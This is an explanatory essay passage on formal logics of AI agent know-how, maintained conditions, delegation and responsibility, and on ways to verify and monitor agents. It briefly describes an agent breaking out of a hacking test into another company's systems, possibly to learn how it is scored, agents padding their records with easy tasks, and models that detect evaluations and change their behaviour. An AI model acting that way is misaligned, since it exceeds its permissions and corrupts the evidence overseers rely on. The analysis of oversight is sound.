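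Extending the theorem to the principal requires one more premise, that the principal accepts every scenario in which the agent's strategy succeeds, including the means the agent uses. If a household robot warms a room by burning the furniture, it intends what its owner asked for, but the owner would reject that scenario. The premise is hard to establish because no principal can list every unacceptable way of warming a room.

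A principal can sometimes tell that the premise has failed without knowing what the agent was aiming at. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills on a practice network, and the agent breaks into another company's systems, perhaps to find out how the test is scored. Investigators can only infer the motive. One causal test is whether the agent would still have broken in if it had already known how the scoring worked, but the principal would have rejected the break-in either way.

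### What do conditions to be maintained add?

Even if a principal can't list every bad method, it can still name some conditions that must hold throughout, such as "the agent stays inside the test environment". Singh links intentions to maintain a condition with *safety* in computing, the property that something bad never happens, and intentions to achieve an outcome with liveness.

Knowing how to achieve one thing and knowing how to maintain another does not add up to knowing how to do both. The robot assistant may know how to get upstairs, and know how to keep its charge above 10% by staying near its charger. If the climb takes it down to 5%, it cannot do both. The designer can combine Singh's definitions of the two kinds of know-how. Write Kh(p, q) for "the agent knows how to achieve p while maintaining q". It is true if either of these conditions holds:

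- K p ∧ Km q: the agent knows that p holds and knows how to maintain q from now on.
- K q, and there is an action a such that K(E⟨a⟩true ∧ A[a] Kh(p, q)): the agent knows that q holds, and knows of an available action after which it is sure still to know how to achieve p while maintaining q.

As in Singh's original definition of know-how, the number of steps to p must be finite. The condition Km q matters once the agent reaches p. A robot that arrives upstairs with 12% of its charge has not yet broken the rule, but if there is no charger upstairs and going back down uses another 5%, it soon will.

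Maintained conditions also help when success is uncertain. A designer may have to accept that the robot reaches the top of the stairs only 95% of the time, but can still require that it know how to avoid a fall after every action.

In *Communications*, obeying a prohibition also requires that an agent never do anything that could leave it unable to prevent the prohibited condition. For example, a robot told not to let a door come open must not open a window if a breeze might then push the door open, unless it latches the door first.

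Singh defines preventing a condition as knowing how to reach a moment after which the condition can never occur. This is too strong for many useful prohibitions. For example, a robot could not obey an order never to let its battery run flat, because no finite series of actions makes that impossible for ever. Singh recognises that the definition may be too strong and mentions continual prevention as an alternative. His later definition of maintenance supplies this alternative, since under it the robot obeys if each of its actions is sure to leave it knowing how to keep some charge in the battery.

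The wording of a prohibition also determines whose actions it covers. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of negative responsibility. The distinction matters when an agent that can call on helpers is told, for example, to protect a company's customer records.

| Kind of responsibility | What the agent must ensure | Does it cover deletion by a helper? | Does it cover a disk failure? |
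|---|---|---|---|
| Forbearance | The agent does not delete the records itself | No | No |
| Interdiction | Nobody deletes the records | Yes | No |
| Prohibition | The records are never missing | Yes | Yes |

On its own, the instruction "do not delete the records" could require only forbearance, meaning that the agent must not delete them itself. Under that reading, an agent that had a helper delete them would have complied.

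### Who answers for a delegated goal?

Norman and Reed's logic has two basic statements about responsibility. SₓA means that agent x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A, and Tₓα means that x is responsible for action α being performed, whoever performs it. They describe delegation by putting one statement inside another, so SₓSᵧA means that x is responsible for y's being responsible for achieving A.

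They take their main rule from a legal maxim that someone who acts through another acts himself:

SₓSᵧA → SₓA

A principal that delegates a goal therefore stays responsible for it. If the second agent passes the goal to a third, applying the rule twice shows that the principal is still responsible, and the same holds for longer chains.

The rule must be applied carefully when the delegate acts later. In Norman and Reed's example, a consultant releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, and the patient goes home and kills his family. The consultant was responsible for making the killing possible, which could support a charge of negligence if the consultant should have foreseen it, but it does not follow that the consultant was responsible for the killing itself. Norman and Reed prefer a rule that supports only the conclusion that the consultant made the killing possible, and they think legal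 systems generally do the same. By this reasoning, someone who gives an agent access to a payment system is responsible for making misuse possible, and how much they are to blame depends partly on what they could have foreseen.

In this logic, SₓA also implies that A is true, so the operator describes responsibility for what an agent brings about. It does not describe the position of an agent that accepted a task and failed, which a principal often needs to know, or indicate whether the delegate was a sensible choice.

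Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone addressed that choice in their work on trust and delegation in the late 1990s. They analysed trust as a set of beliefs that lead one agent to rely on another, including beliefs that the other is competent, is willing and will persist. These correspond closely to know-how, intention and persistence in the success theorem. But the principal's beliefs may be false, whereas the theorem requires that the agent actually meet these conditions.

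Khan and Lespérance prove a success theorem for an agent that needs help. Their example is a safe that explodes if anyone dials the wrong combination. One agent wants to open the safe but does not know the combination. It knows that a second agent has the combination and is willing to help, so it plans to ask for the combination, receive it and dial it. The first agent can open the safe because, at each step, it knows that whoever has to act next will know what to do and intend to do it. The proof assumes that nothing interferes, and the theory lets an agent delegate specific actions but not goals. People who use current AI agents mostly delegate goals and let the agent choose the actions, so the theorem does not cover those cases.

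Proposals from 2026 for delegating goals offer safeguards rather than proofs. Tomašev and colleagues define trust as how strongly a principal believes that an agent can carry out a task within the stated constraints and the unstated intent. They would give an agent with a good record more freedom and less supervision, but they point out that an agent could build such a record by accepting only easy tasks. In sensitive areas, they would grant permissions only for as long as a task lasts, and an agent that delegates part of its work to a helper could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. When the principal can't monitor a helper directly, the agent that delegated to it would monitor it and sign a report, and an independent party would certify that agent's monitoring methods.

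*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential for the same purpose. It names the human owner who issues it and the one agent that may use it. It expires at a set time, but the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. Under Norman and Reed's rule, the owner remains responsible, and the credential lets investigators identify the owner.

These safeguards limit the damage if the agent's intentions differ from its principal's, and they leave evidence afterwards, but none of them shows that the intentions match.

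### Can anyone check these requirements?

For a small, finite model, a computer can check know-how by working backwards from the outcome, as in the example of the automatic door.

The difficulty is the size of the model. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into about a million states, and 40 into about a trillion. The agent's ignorance adds to the difficulty, because the computer may have to consider every set of states the agent might be unable to tell apart. Ten facts give 1,024 states, but the number of possible sets of those states has 309 digits. Singh acknowledged in *Communications* that no automated methods were available for his logic.

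One reply is to check only whether a given design meets a specification. In *Conclusions and Future Work*, Singh expects this to be much more tractable than finding out whether any design could. He also recommends looking for restricted languages in which computers can reason efficiently. A cash machine or a warehouse robot with a few dozen possible situations is a reasonable candidate for such checking, but an agent that can browse the whole web is not.

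Verification also has to be worth its cost. Tomašev and colleagues note that negotiating, drawing up a contract and verifying the result may cost more than a short, routine task is worth. For tasks with grave consequences, rigorous monitoring may make an AI agent more expensive than a person.

The objection from learned systems is harder to answer. In Singh's account, the designer supplies the agent's strategy, but nobody wrote down the strategy of an agent built on a language model. The agent's written reasoning is not a safe substitute, since it does not always match what goes on inside the model. One partial answer is to judge agents by their obligations instead of their intentions. Singh argues in *Commitments for MAS* that commitments between agents are quite different from the commitments long discussed in AI and philosophy. A commitment between agents is something one owes another,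 so an observer can check whether an agent has kept it without knowing that agent's strategy.

Such checks can take place while the agent runs. A monitor follows only the scenario that happens, so it doesn't have to examine the trillions of states. It can detect a breach of a maintained condition as soon as the breach occurs. It can never show that an agent has failed to achieve something "eventually", because the agent might still succeed, so a goal needs a deadline before anyone can monitor it. Irreversible acts, such as deleting a database, need a check beforehand because detection may come too late.

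A principal can also settle for statistical evidence. If an agent succeeds in all n independent trials, the principal can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least r, provided that rⁿ is at most 5%.

| Success rate to establish | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the agent fails once, establishing a 99% rate takes 473 trials instead of 299. The calculation requires no knowledge of the agent's strategy, but the trials must resemble the work to come. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which leading models detected evaluations and changed their behaviour, so even a long series of successes may not show how an agent will act in use.

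Limits on what the agent can do avoid this problem, because they do not depend on how it chooses. If no action available to the agent can delete the records, they are safe from it whatever its strategy. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the agent's surroundings. It fails, for example, if the designer's model omits a maintenance program that deletes old files and the agent can start that program.
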